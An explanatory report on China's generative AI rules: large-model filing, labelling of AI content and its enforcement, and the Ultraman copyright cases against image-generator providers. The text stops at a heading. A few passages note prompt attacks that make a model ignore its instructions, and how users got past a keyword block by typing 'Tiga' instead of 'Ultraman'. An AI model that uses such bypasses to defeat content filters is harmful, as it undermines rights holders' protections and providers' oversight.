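Chinese companies deal with two filing systems. The older one, algorithm filing, began in 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies file online, and those rules give them up to ten working days after launch to do so. For generative AI, regulators added a much more demanding procedure, which practitioners call large-model filing. It applies to the services covered by Article 17, which in practice include most public chatbots and image generators.

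The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps:

1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and obtains a form.
2. It prepares its documents, including a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, its data-labelling rules, its blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It assesses the service and sets up test accounts, some with its moderation filters switched on and some without them.
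4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

The two kinds of test account let officials see both the model's own answers and the answers users would get, so a company would struggle to hide that it relies too heavily on its filters.

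The most detailed account of the testing is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described repeated rounds of retraining until the CAC was satisfied, and some said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies. They agreed that officials cared most about content, but disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests themselves or only forwarded the paperwork. The Guangzhou guide now clearly gives the provincial office a testing role.

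A service that directly calls a filed model, usually through a programming interface, can use a simpler procedure called registration. The CAC's local office handles it, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment report. For example, a travel website can register a chatbot that passes questions to a filed model. If the website retrains the model on its own data first, it would presumably need a full filing, because the regulators tested a different version.

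Whichever procedure applies, the Cyberspace Administration of China requires the service to display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on its product page.

### Filing or licensing

Scholars disagree about whether this system is a form of licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices rather than get a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan described regulators withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which made the process more like licensing.

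The Guangzhou procedure supports Sheehan's view. A regulator that can test a service before launch, demand changes and withhold the filing number has most of the power of a licensing authority. One difference is that a company can always adjust its model and try again, though a start-up that spends a year in the process may run out of money. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate.

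Figures from Bit Wise, the CAC and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) show that the number of successful filings has grown quickly. The figures for the end of 2024 are calculated from MLex's annual increases and totals.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
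| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. In September and October 2026, 224 applications completed registration and 133 services completed filing. Companies that build on someone else's model make up more of the market than before. For these companies, regulators rely heavily on tests they ran on the underlying model.

The new filings in those two months included three services that run on phones and one companion-style service. Foreign companies can also complete the process. A headline in 第一财经's business news report *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) said Apple's AI service had completed filing for use on tablets and laptops.

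Local governments reward companies that file successfully. Cui Xinglu 崔星璐, Fan Yiying 范艺颖, Wei Risheng 魏日升 and colleagues (2026) collected dozens of these schemes in *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a guide for companies. Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area pays RMB 1 million (about US$140,000) for a new filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers up to RMB 5 million per company for filings and registrations together, and Hangzhou contributes up to RMB 500,000 based on the cost of testing. Such a payment could cover much of a small company's filing costs. The schemes also give local officials a reason to want filings to succeed, which may conflict with the provincial office's job of finding faults.

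### Duties after launch

After filing, a provider has to keep its filters and tests up to date, because new events create new sensitive subjects and users invent new ways of referring to old ones. Under the standard's reference methods, the provider updates its keyword library at least once a week and its question sets at least once a month.

The provider must use keywords, classifiers or similar tools to screen what users type. It must also publish a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. Under the 2024 limit of five such inputs in a day, a historian or a novelist could easily have been suspended, but a provider can now set a higher limit. The provider must also watch for attacks, such as inputs that make a model ignore its instructions.

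The standard is less specific about outputs. It requires providers to have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. These staff must follow national policy, analyse complaints and help to improve the answers. When monitoring reveals a safety problem, the provider must deal with it promptly and improve the model through further training. The standard expressly requires a filter on generated content only for models that run on a user's device. Without a filter, though, an online provider would find it hard to meet its duty under Article 14 to stop illegal content promptly.

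Models on phones and laptops are harder to supervise because they can run offline. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the device must contain a security module that checks outputs against keywords and keeps logs. When the device goes online, it must receive new keywords and security settings. A phone that stays offline for months would keep using an outdated keyword list, and the standard offers no real solution.

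A provider must carry out a new security assessment after an important update to its model, but the standard does not define "important". Companies now update their models often, so treating every change as important would mean testing almost continuously. But if a provider counts no change as important, it could end up running a very different model from the one it filed.

### Enforcement against unfiled services

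App stores were enforcing permit requirements before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), by Xie Shipo 解石坡 and Zhao Pan 赵攀 of the law firm Han Kun. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China and referred them to earlier rules on synthetic media. A store can enforce the rules more efficiently than an agency that has to investigate each developer, because it can remove an app from every user's search results at once.

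Regulators cited "content security risks" in both AI cases that the CAC published in September 2026, according to Xinhua, but did not allege that either service had produced anything illegal. The warning to the Jiangsu reseller shows that a provider can be penalized solely for missing the security assessment. The Chongqing platform received no heavier penalty than the reseller, although it had generated prohibited material.

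The September cases also revive an old confusion over what "security assessment" means. The regulators relied on both the AI rules and separate rules for online services that can sway public opinion. Bit Wise traced this older type of assessment to 2018 and described its use for generative AI in 2023 as a temporary arrangement that large-model filing had replaced. The regulators evidently still consider it to be in force. Companies that build on a filed model do not have to submit an assessment report to register, yet the regulators faulted the Jiangsu reseller for not having done an assessment. They did not state whether it had registered. Until they clarify the point, such companies would be wise to carry out an assessment and keep the report.

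## The 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content

Chinese providers must mark the text, images, sound and video that their services generate, so that people can recognise the material as AI-made and officials can trace it to a company. The duty goes back to the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, which the CAC and two ministries issued on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT was released. They took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for technology that generates or edits text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes, so it includes face-swapping as well as chatbots.

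Article 17 of these provisions requires a conspicuous label on content that might confuse or mislead the public. The requirement covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or altered faces, realistic virtual scenes, and other services that generate or significantly alter content. Article 16 also requires the provider to add a technical mark that does not interfere with use, and to keep logs.

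The provisions required a label to be conspicuous and in a "reasonable" position, but set no rules on its wording, size or duration. They did not specify what the technical mark should contain, so one company's software might be unable to read another's marks. They also gave social media platforms no procedure for checking the videos that users upload. Article 12 of the Interim Measures repeated the labelling duty in 2023 but did not add these details.

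Four agencies led by the CAC issued the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the Labelling Measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025. A national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day and sets out the technical requirements. It is mandatory, unlike the security standard used for filing. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes such standards as having almost the same authority as laws and regulations.

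### Labels that people can see or hear

The Labelling Measures require an explicit label, which a person can see or hear, only in the situations listed in Article 17 of the 2022 provisions. The test is therefore still whether the content could mislead the public. But the standard's list of typical cases includes ordinary image, music and video generators, so few consumer services could safely assume they are exempt.

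A label in words must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with a word meaning "generated" or "synthesised". The other requirements depend on the medium:

| Medium | Form of the label | Position | Minimum size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but it must be legible |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
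| Audio | Spoken words at normal speed, or a rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but the rhythm must be clear |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; optional later | 5% of the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening screen; optional later | 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat window or similar interface | Words that stay on the screen | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the window | None, but they must be legible |

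On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels high. The label must appear for at least two seconds, regardless of the video's length.

The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, defended this choice in an article of 2 February 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. He argued that some recordings are too short for a spoken notice and that the rhythm interrupts listeners less. The corner mark for text follows the same reasoning and imitates the "TM" on trademarks. The rhythm's weakness is that listeners who do not know Morse code hear only four beeps.

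### What the file must record

An implicit label is information stored in the file for machines to read. It goes into the metadata, the descriptive data that a file contains alongside its picture or sound. Providers must add it under Article 5 of the Labelling Measures, and the standard sets a common format, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The field records:

- whether the content is AI-generated (value 1), possibly AI-generated (2) or suspected of being so (3);
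- the provider's name or code, and its unique number for the item;
- the name or code of the platform that distributes the item, and the platform's own number for it.

When the provider first writes the label, no platform is involved yet, so the provider enters its own details in the platform fields too.

The label does not name the user, but the 2022 provisions require providers to verify users' real identities and keep logs, so an investigator with the item's number could probably ask the provider which user's account produced it.

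Companies can, but do not have to, use two reserved fields for security information, such as a digital signature that would reveal tampering. Without a signature, anyone with suitable software can rewrite the label or add one to a genuine photograph. The Labelling Measures also encourage providers to add a digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself, but neither the Measures nor the standard requires one.

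### One video from the generator to a social media platform

Suppose a user asks a video generator for a clip of a flooded railway station. The provider puts the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the opening frames and adds a metadata label containing the value 1, the provider's name and a number for the clip. If the provider lets the user download the clip, it must make sure the downloaded file contains the visible label.

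The user then posts the clip on a social media platform. Article 10 requires the user to declare that it is AI-generated, using a labelling tool that the platform must supply. The platform must also check the file's metadata for the provider's label. If it finds the label, it displays a conspicuous notice around the video, even if the user declared nothing, and adds its own name and number to the metadata.

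If a viewer downloads the clip and posts it on a second platform, that platform replaces the first platform's details with its own and leaves the provider's details in the file. An investigator could identify the provider and the latest platform, but not any earlier platforms. Yu wrote that recording every platform would make tracing easier but would raise the costs of transmission, storage and processing.

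Many files reach a platform without a metadata label, so Article 6 distinguishes three situations:

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A metadata label showing that the content is AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No metadata label, but the user declares AI use | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

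Under this test, a video gets a weaker notice if the user admits to using AI than if the user says nothing but leaves the metadata intact. If the only sign is a visible "AI-generated" mark in the picture, the notice says only that AI use is suspected, presumably because anyone can add those words to a real video. If the platform finds nothing and the user stays silent, the video gets no notice. According to Yu, platforms have no general duty to run AI detectors, because the regulators took account of what platforms can recognise.

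Before listing an app, an app store must ask whether the app offers generative AI and, if so, check the developer's labelling materials. Providers must also submit such materials when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment.

### Files without a visible label, and the ban on removal

Article 9 allows a provider to supply a file without a visible label if the user, such as a film studio, requests it and the service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling and use. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The file must still carry a metadata label, and a user who later posts it online must declare that it is AI-generated.

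This arrangement depends heavily on the user's honesty. The provider does not have to check what the user does with the file, and if a faked video spreads eight months later, the provider may already have deleted the log showing who received it.

Article 10 prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from supplying tools or services to do so. An app that advertises one-click removal of AI labels would be an obvious target. The ban on forgery also protects genuine material, since a company could otherwise discredit a real video of its factory by adding an AI label to it. The word "maliciously" seems to exempt someone who loses the metadata by taking a screenshot. However, the 2022 provisions, which are still in force, prohibit removing labels by technical means and do not mention malice.

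Like the Interim Measures, the Labelling Measures contain no fines of their own, and Article 13 refers regulators to other laws and rules.

### Enforcement since September 2025

The first published action against providers came less than three months after the rules took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) dates it to 25 November 2025. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that regulators summoned the operators of a group of apps and ordered them to correct their labelling by set deadlines, and that some apps were removed from app stores or shut down.

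The three services that the CAC disciplined on 28 April 2026, including CapCut, all belong to ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok. The CAC said it had penalised those responsible but gave no details, according to Reuters.

In September 2026, regulators took a Sichuan mini-program offline. This is the most useful case for engineers because the notice listed the service's faults. HexCode reported that the service had no visible labels, no metadata labels, and no visible labels on exported files. An on-screen caption alone would not have fixed all of these faults.

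Regulators have penalised far more uploaders than providers. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the authorities announced they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. The violations included invented incidents and impersonations of public figures, so some of the material would have been unlawful even with a label. The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, gives a much higher number of accounts for early May.

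That month the CAC also stopped relying on voluntary disclosure and told video platforms to make every uploader choose one of six tags before posting: fictional content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion, or "no label needed". About a month later, the state broadcaster CCTV tested 12 platforms for its report *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026). Ten had the tags, but JD.com and Baidu's publishing service still let its reporter post without choosing one. Uploaders can also choose a false tag, and "no label needed" does not appear on the video.

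The CAC notice *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026) reports that by July the platforms had removed more than 241,000 short videos and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times. These totals cover all six tags, and every example in the notice was a staged story, such as a man posing as a single father who delivers food with his child, so the figures are little help in estimating how much AI content goes unlabelled.

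### Lost metadata, false flags and ignored labels

There is strong evidence that metadata is fragile, mostly from research on C2PA, an international standard for signed metadata that companies such as Adobe support. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that a screenshot removes this metadata and that some social media sites delete it during upload. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security threats, says that platforms routinely delete it.

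Chinese law partly addresses this problem by requiring platforms to read the label and update it, but that does not help if the label disappears before the upload. In the flood example, the user could trim the first two seconds of the clip, which may be the only part with a visible label, and record the rest from a screen. The recording would contain neither label. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer can avoid the provider's labels because no provider is involved. In both cases, the platform would have to rely on the user's declaration or its own detection.

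*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that platforms can usefully treat missing metadata as suspicious only if genuine material also has metadata about its origin. The Chinese rules require labels only on AI content, so a platform's software cannot use metadata to tell a real video from a fake one without its label.

Watermarks survive much more editing. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that one image watermark, SynthID-Image, remained readable more than 99% of the time after common edits, and that another, Stable Signature, was over 90% reliable with 90% of the picture cropped away. The results for text are weaker. Paraphrasing easily damages one well-known method, and another needs long passages. The survey also concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who knows how the system works. For images, though, a mandatory watermark would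 in most cases stop people from removing the label by taking a screenshot, which the current Chinese requirement cannot do.

Detection software can find unlabelled material, but it also flags real work. If a platform receives a million genuine videos a day and its detector misclassifies 1% of them, it will mark 10,000 genuine videos a day as suspected AI. A platform's wrong flag on a user's text has already led to a case in the Beijing Internet Court. The Labelling Measures prohibit harming others through improper labelling, but give users no procedure for appealing a "suspected" notice.

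Platforms elsewhere face the same difficulty. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found 13 platforms that automatically label AI content in at least some cases. On TikTok, the uploader cannot remove such a label.

Critics also worry that people will stop noticing labels that appear everywhere. This is plausible given how much is labelled. By Yu's preliminary count, the major providers labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and the major platforms added notices to more than 220 million. Someone who uses a chatbot every day constantly sees the label on text they already know is AI-generated, and may overlook it when it matters, such as on a faked video.

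There is little evidence yet on whether this is happening. In a survey by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them effective and helpful for identifying AI content. The survey measured opinions, not people's ability to identify such content, and a month is too short for fatigue to show. Independent research is also scarce. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of four large platforms in the EU, found little systematic evidence on how platforms apply AI labels in practice.

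In the regulators' main reply to the technical objections, Yu accepts that watermarks are robust but argues that many small and medium-sized websites lack the skills to handle them. Yu adds that the reserved security fields let each company choose the protection it can manage. This argument is reasonable for a small video site but much weaker for the largest providers, which could add watermarks at the source even if small platforms could not read them.

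Yu also claims that labelling has reduced the space for false information, but cites counts of labels rather than any measure of falsehoods. Labelling probably works when people post AI content carelessly or without thinking about the rules, and a missing label is a breach that regulators can easily prove. Labelling is unlikely to stop a skilled forger. The CAC plans further work on watermarks, detection and getting platforms to recognise each other's metadata labels, as well as labelling guidelines for AI agents and virtual humans.

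## The Guangzhou Ultraman ruling on an image generator

On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) ordered a company to pay damages over pictures of Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese television franchise, that its AI image generator had produced. The case number is (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu 113. The court was possibly the first anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement. According to KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, it was also the first to interpret the Interim Measures, which were then less than six months old.

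### The website and the claim

The claimant, Shanghai Character License Administrative Co. (SCLA), held an exclusive Chinese licence to the Ultraman character from its owner, Tsuburaya Productions, including the right to sue. The defendant, which the court did not name, ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator. The court called the site "Tab". Tab had no image model of its own and sent users' requests through a programming interface to a model owned by another company, which the court also left unnamed.

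In late December 2023, SCLA found that Tab generated pictures of Ultraman on request. *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* (Wu Nan 呉楠, 2025) lists three of the prompts. "Generate Ultraman" produced a picture that matched the character. A request to combine Ultraman with long hair produced the same figure with hair, and a request for an illustration produced a drawn version. Users could download all these pictures.

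SCLA asked for RMB 300,000 (about US$42,000), an order to stop the generation, and the deletion of Ultraman material from the training data. The company replied that it had stopped as soon as it received the court papers, that it had done no training, and that a third party provided the drawing function. It also argued that SCLA had not proved any loss, and denied having received any membership fees. The court ruled one month and three days after SCLA filed the case, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024).

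### Reproduction and adaptation

In a Chinese copyright case, the claimant must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. The court inferred access from Ultraman's fame. Large video sites such as iQiyi carry the series, and the defendant offered no evidence that it had not come across the character.

The court compared ten generated pictures with Ultraman Tiga in his "composite" form. Three closely matched him in several important features: a line running from the crystal on his forehead to his mouth, egg-shaped eyes on either side of that line, a V-shaped chest guard of alternating stripes, and a silver body. The court held that these three pictures infringed the right of reproduction.

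The other seven pictures kept some of the features and added new ones. Three were in an illustrated style, and four merged Ultraman with other cartoon characters. All seven infringed the right of adaptation, which covers making a new work from an existing one.

SCLA also claimed infringement of the right to disseminate a work over information networks, which covers making it available to the public online. The court did not examine this claim because it had already found that the same conduct infringed the other two rights. Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* reports an infringement of this right, but KWM, Bird & Bird and Beijing East IP's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable Of Copyright Infringement* (2024) all state that the court left the point undecided. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a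 picture that one customer sees on request has reached "the public".

### Reasonable care and the three failings

The company mainly argued that another firm's model had drawn the pictures. The court rejected this defence by applying Article 22 of the Interim Measures, whose definition of a provider includes those offering services through a programming interface. As a provider, the company was responsible for its service. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* reports that the court also cited Article 14, on stopping illegal content.

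For damages, the court asked whether the company had been at fault. It observed that people can use generative AI for lawful and unlawful purposes, and that a provider must therefore take reasonable care. It defined that care with the Interim Measures and the 2022 provisions on deep synthesis, and found three precautions missing:

| Missing precaution | Rule | The court's reason for requiring it |
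|---|---|---|
| Complaint channel | Interim Measures, Article 15 | Rights holders need a way to report infringing pictures |
| Warning to users | Interim Measures, Article 4 | Users may not realise that generated pictures can infringe someone's copyright |
| Clear AI label | Interim Measures, Article 12; deep synthesis provisions, Article 17 | The public can tell what is AI-made, and rights holders can take better-targeted action |

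The site still had no complaint channel on the day of the trial. It also had no user agreement that mentioned other people's rights.

### The remedies

After receiving the court papers, the company blocked the word "Ultraman" and any phrase containing it. At trial, SCLA showed that users could get around the block by typing "Tiga" alone. The court ordered the company to take further measures so that users who enter Ultraman-related prompts in the normal way no longer receive substantially similar pictures.

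The order lets the company choose how to achieve the required result. A longer list of names would block prompts containing "Tiga" or "Dyna", another Ultraman character, but not a prompt describing a silver giant with a crystal on his forehead. The reference to normal use, however, suggests that the company need not stop every such attempt. KWM's summary is stricter, extending the duty to "any Ultraman-related prompts". Under that standard, the company would probably also need software that compares each picture with the protected character before the user sees it.

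The court refused to order the deletion of training data because the company had not trained the model. The refusal is logical, but it limits what SCLA won. The unnamed model could presumably still draw Ultraman, and any other website that used it could keep supplying the same pictures. SCLA would have to sue those websites one by one, or find and sue the model's owner.

The court awarded SCLA RMB 10,000 (about US$1,400), including expenses, which was a thirtieth of its claim. The evidence did not establish SCLA's loss or the company's profit, so the court set the sum at its discretion. It weighed Ultraman's fame and SCLA's costs in gathering evidence against the company's partly successful blocking and the limited reach of a function that, according to Wolters Kluwer, only paying members could use. The two sides split the court fee of RMB 2,900 almost equally.

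Xu explains that the usual methods of calculating damages fail here because the profit on a pirated copy is a poor guide to the profit on a generated picture, and one character accounts for a tiny share of a service's output. Xu even suggests that the RMB 10,000 award may have been slightly punitive if Tab generated only a few pictures of Ultraman.

### Whether the missing precautions would have prevented the copying

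The infringement in this case was generating the pictures, so labeling them "AI-generated" would not have prevented it. A labeled picture of Ultraman is still a copy. The court required labels because of what can happen later, for instance if a trader prints a picture on T-shirts and buyers take them for licensed goods. Labels benefit the rights holder in such cases.

A warning in the terms of service might have deterred a few users, but most people who type "generate Ultraman" want an image of the character, and a warning is unlikely to change their minds.

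The missing complaint channel is a better ground for finding fault. The company started blocking as soon as SCLA sued, so it would probably have responded to a complaint, and SCLA might not have needed to sue. But a complaint channel only helps after somebody has noticed the first copies.

To prevent those first copies, the company would have had to filter the names of famous characters from the start or check the pictures it generated. The court treated filtering as a remedy and did not list it among the three failings, so it left open whether a careful provider must filter before anyone complains. *Ultrainfringing* (Ghosh, 2024) identified the hard question for later cases as how much filtering the law requires and what triggers the duty.

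In *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, Jiang and Wu (2024) explain the gap by arguing that the court's focus on the duty of care shifted the burden of proof on causation to the defendant and avoided the evidence problems that claimants face in Europe and America. Wu Nan proposes making this a general rule, so that courts would presume causation once a provider has neglected the three precautions.

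Such a presumption would help claimants, who cannot see inside a model, but its legal basis is doubtful. The Civil Code expressly reverses the burden of proving causation for some kinds of harm, such as pollution, but not for AI services.

The result is easier to defend if the company did the copying itself. Its service drew the pictures, so its conduct is clearly linked to the infringement, and the three failings are needed only to show that it was careless. This defence is weak, however, because the carelessness has little to do with the copying, just as a driver is not at fault for a crash merely because the car's registration has expired.

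### Who made the picture

The court's approach therefore depends on treating the company, not the user, as the copier. Xiong argues that this is a mistake because the user supplies the intention and determines the result, while the platform neither stores the picture in advance nor offers it unprompted. The same prompt can also produce different pictures each time. Xiong compares the service to a search engine, which responds to whatever people type, and would hold the company liable only if it encouraged infringing prompts or failed to act when it should have.

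A search engine is a poor comparison here because it finds pictures that somebody else has already made. SCLA's prompts named Ultraman but, as Wu points out, did not describe the coloured lines on his body or the line down his face. The service supplied those details. A user who wrote two hundred words specifying every stripe would have a much larger part in the result. Bird & Bird notes that American defendants have accused claimants of using carefully crafted prompts to "hack" their systems in this way, but SCLA got its images without such prompts.

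Indirect liability also presents a practical difficulty. It normally requires a user who infringed, but the prompts that Wu described were SCLA's own, and a licensee that generates pictures to collect evidence is hardly infringing its own rights. SCLA would therefore have had to prove what other customers had generated, and only the company had those records.

Even if the service made the picture, the model's owner contributed more to the picture than Tab did. Wu's reasons for holding Tab liable are that it controlled the service and profited from it. Tab's keyword block, though imperfect, showed that it could influence what users received. Japan's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1988 when it treated a club as the user of the music its customers sang at karaoke, because the club managed the singing and earned money from it. The evidence of profit is weaker in Tab's case, since Tab denied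 receiving any fees.

Wu adds that rights holders need someone they can find and sue. If a website could escape liability by pointing to an undisclosed supplier, many infringements would go unpunished or cost too much to pursue. Liability also gives websites a reason to choose their suppliers carefully and to demand compensation clauses in their contracts. But a small website may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, and it cannot retrain the supplier's model or inspect its data.

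The court did not rule on whether the model's owner was also liable, because SCLA did not sue it. Article 22's definition of a provider may fit the owner better than it fits Tab. In HFG's translation, the definition includes offering AI services "by providing programmable interfaces", and the owner provided the interface that Tab used. Tab's company was still a provider under the main part of the definition, but the owner could be one as well.

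The court's finding on access is harder to justify. The court asked whether the website's operator could have seen Ultraman, but the operator's staff did not draw the images. Technically, access depends on whether the model's training data contained Ultraman, which only the model's owner would know. Wu asks whose access should count and warns that if a work's presence on the internet is enough to prove access, a user who arrives at a similar picture by coincidence, after many rounds of prompting, could infringe too. In this case, the prompts named the character, so coincidence was not a plausible explanation.

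Not all courts have followed the Guangzhou court in treating the provider as the copier. In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court found only contributory infringement in a different Ultraman dispute, according to *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026).

### Whether breaking an administrative rule proves fault

The Guangzhou court quickly inferred that the company was at fault because it had not done what the Interim Measures required and so had not taken reasonable care. Xiong objects that the Measures cannot directly serve as the basis for copyright liability because they derive from public-law statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, that protect national security and the public interest.

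This objection does not formally invalidate the judgment. According to Wu, the court based liability on the Copyright Law and used the Measures to decide what a careful provider would have done. Judges may use a departmental rule in that way. It is harder to decide how much weight courts should give a breach of the Measures.

Xu takes a more favourable view of administrative rules as evidence. Xu writes that, in practice, a provider's fault mostly consists of breaking protective rules, and that the Interim Measures contain several. A protective rule aims to protect particular people from a particular kind of harm. Breaking it is good evidence of fault if the claimant is one of those people and has suffered that harm. For example, if a factory breaks a rule that requires saw guards to protect workers' fingers, a worker injured by the saw can cite the breach as evidence of fault, but a neighbour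 complaining about the noise cannot.

The three rules in the Ultraman case meet this test to different degrees. Article 4 expressly requires providers to respect intellectual property, so it protects companies like SCLA. It does not mention warnings to users, however, so the court had to derive that duty from a general clause. Article 15 gives the public a way to complain, which benefits rights holders among others. The labelling rule exists mainly to stop the public from being misled. The court seems to have anticipated the objection that this rule does not protect rights holders, since it explained that labels also help them.

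A breach is therefore evidence of fault but does not prove it. It should weigh most when the rule protects people in the claimant's position and compliance would probably have reduced the harm. On both counts, the complaint channel was SCLA's strongest point and the label its weakest. A breach is also better evidence of negligence than of intent. Xu argues that a provider can foresee that its system may infringe someone's rights but not which picture will do so, and that knowingly breaking a rule is not the same as wanting the harm.

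Wu argues that a provider that had taken the three precautions would not have been at fault, though it would still have had some responsibility. Presumably it would have had to stop generating the pictures. If courts accepted this argument, a company could avoid damages by providing a complaint form, a paragraph in its terms and a caption, even if its generator produced identical pictures of Ultraman.

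Huang Yuye 黄玉烨 and Yang Yinan 杨依楠 (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, propose protecting providers from liability for outputs in return for a longer list of duties. These include handling complaints, filtering for copyright on request, removing duplicate works from the training data, and correcting models that have memorised their examples too closely. These measures would do much more to prevent copying, but Tab could not have carried out the last two because it did not control the model. The proposal would therefore need separate lists for companies that train models and companies that only call them.

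### A light burden for a young industry

The court may have deliberately kept the duties modest. In a closing passage that Ghosh quotes, it called AI a strategic technology, said the generative AI industry was still young, and concluded that "it is unwise to overburden service providers with duties". It said providers should instead take "reasonable, affordable precautions". All three missing precautions fit that description. Even a small website can add a complaint form and a caption in a few days, whereas most companies could not check every picture against every protected character.

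Zhou Chengxiong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, nevertheless feared that the judgment would make AI companies hesitate to invest and so widen China's gap with its rivals, according to Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* (2024). The market's growth since then gives this fear little support, as the number of services on the CAC's filing list roughly quadrupled between the end of 2024 and October 2026. The RMB 10,000 award was unlikely to stop this growth, which had many causes.

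The blocking order is the heavier burden. A provider can manage to block one character, but the owners of thousands of others could request the same order, and a website that relies on someone else's model would have to comply with each order using only filters.

Few rights holders will hire lawyers and collect evidence for the RMB 10,000 the court awarded, and a provider that expects few lawsuits has little financial reason to prevent copying. Xu describes this as large-scale infringement that costs each victim very little, and concludes that damages alone cannot deter it and that regulators should also impose penalties.

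## The Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings on models trained by users

Twelve days after winning in Guangzhou, SCLA sued a second company over Ultraman, in Hangzhou. The law firm CMS names the defendant as Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology and dates the claim to 20 February 2024. The company ran a platform whose name Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *Landmark Ruling On AI-Generated Content And Copyright Infringement In China* (2025) translates literally as "Tentacle AI". Users could train their own small image models on the platform and share them. They had supplied the pictures used to train the system to draw Ultraman, whereas users of the Guangzhou website had no part in making the model that drew him.

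### How users trained the Ultraman models

The small models were LoRA (low-rank adaptation) models. An image model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, and retraining all of them takes a lot of computing power. LoRA leaves each table W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model runs on W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows contain only 16,000 in total. A user can train a LoRA model with a few dozen pictures and share it as a small file, which works only with the base model.

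On the Hangzhou platform, a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted some settings and started the training. The user could then publish the LoRA model with a cover picture and samples. Other users added the Ultraman model to a base model, typed a prompt and received pictures that closely resembled the character. They could also publish and share these pictures.

SCLA again asked for RMB 300,000. It also wanted the platform to delete all its Ultraman models, images and data, and to block the character's name across the site. The company replied that it had only adapted open-source models and supplied neutral tools with many lawful uses. Users had uploaded all the training pictures, so it claimed safe harbour protection. According to CMS, the company also cited the intellectual property clauses in its user agreement and a procedure for removing infringing content.

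### Contributory liability in Hangzhou

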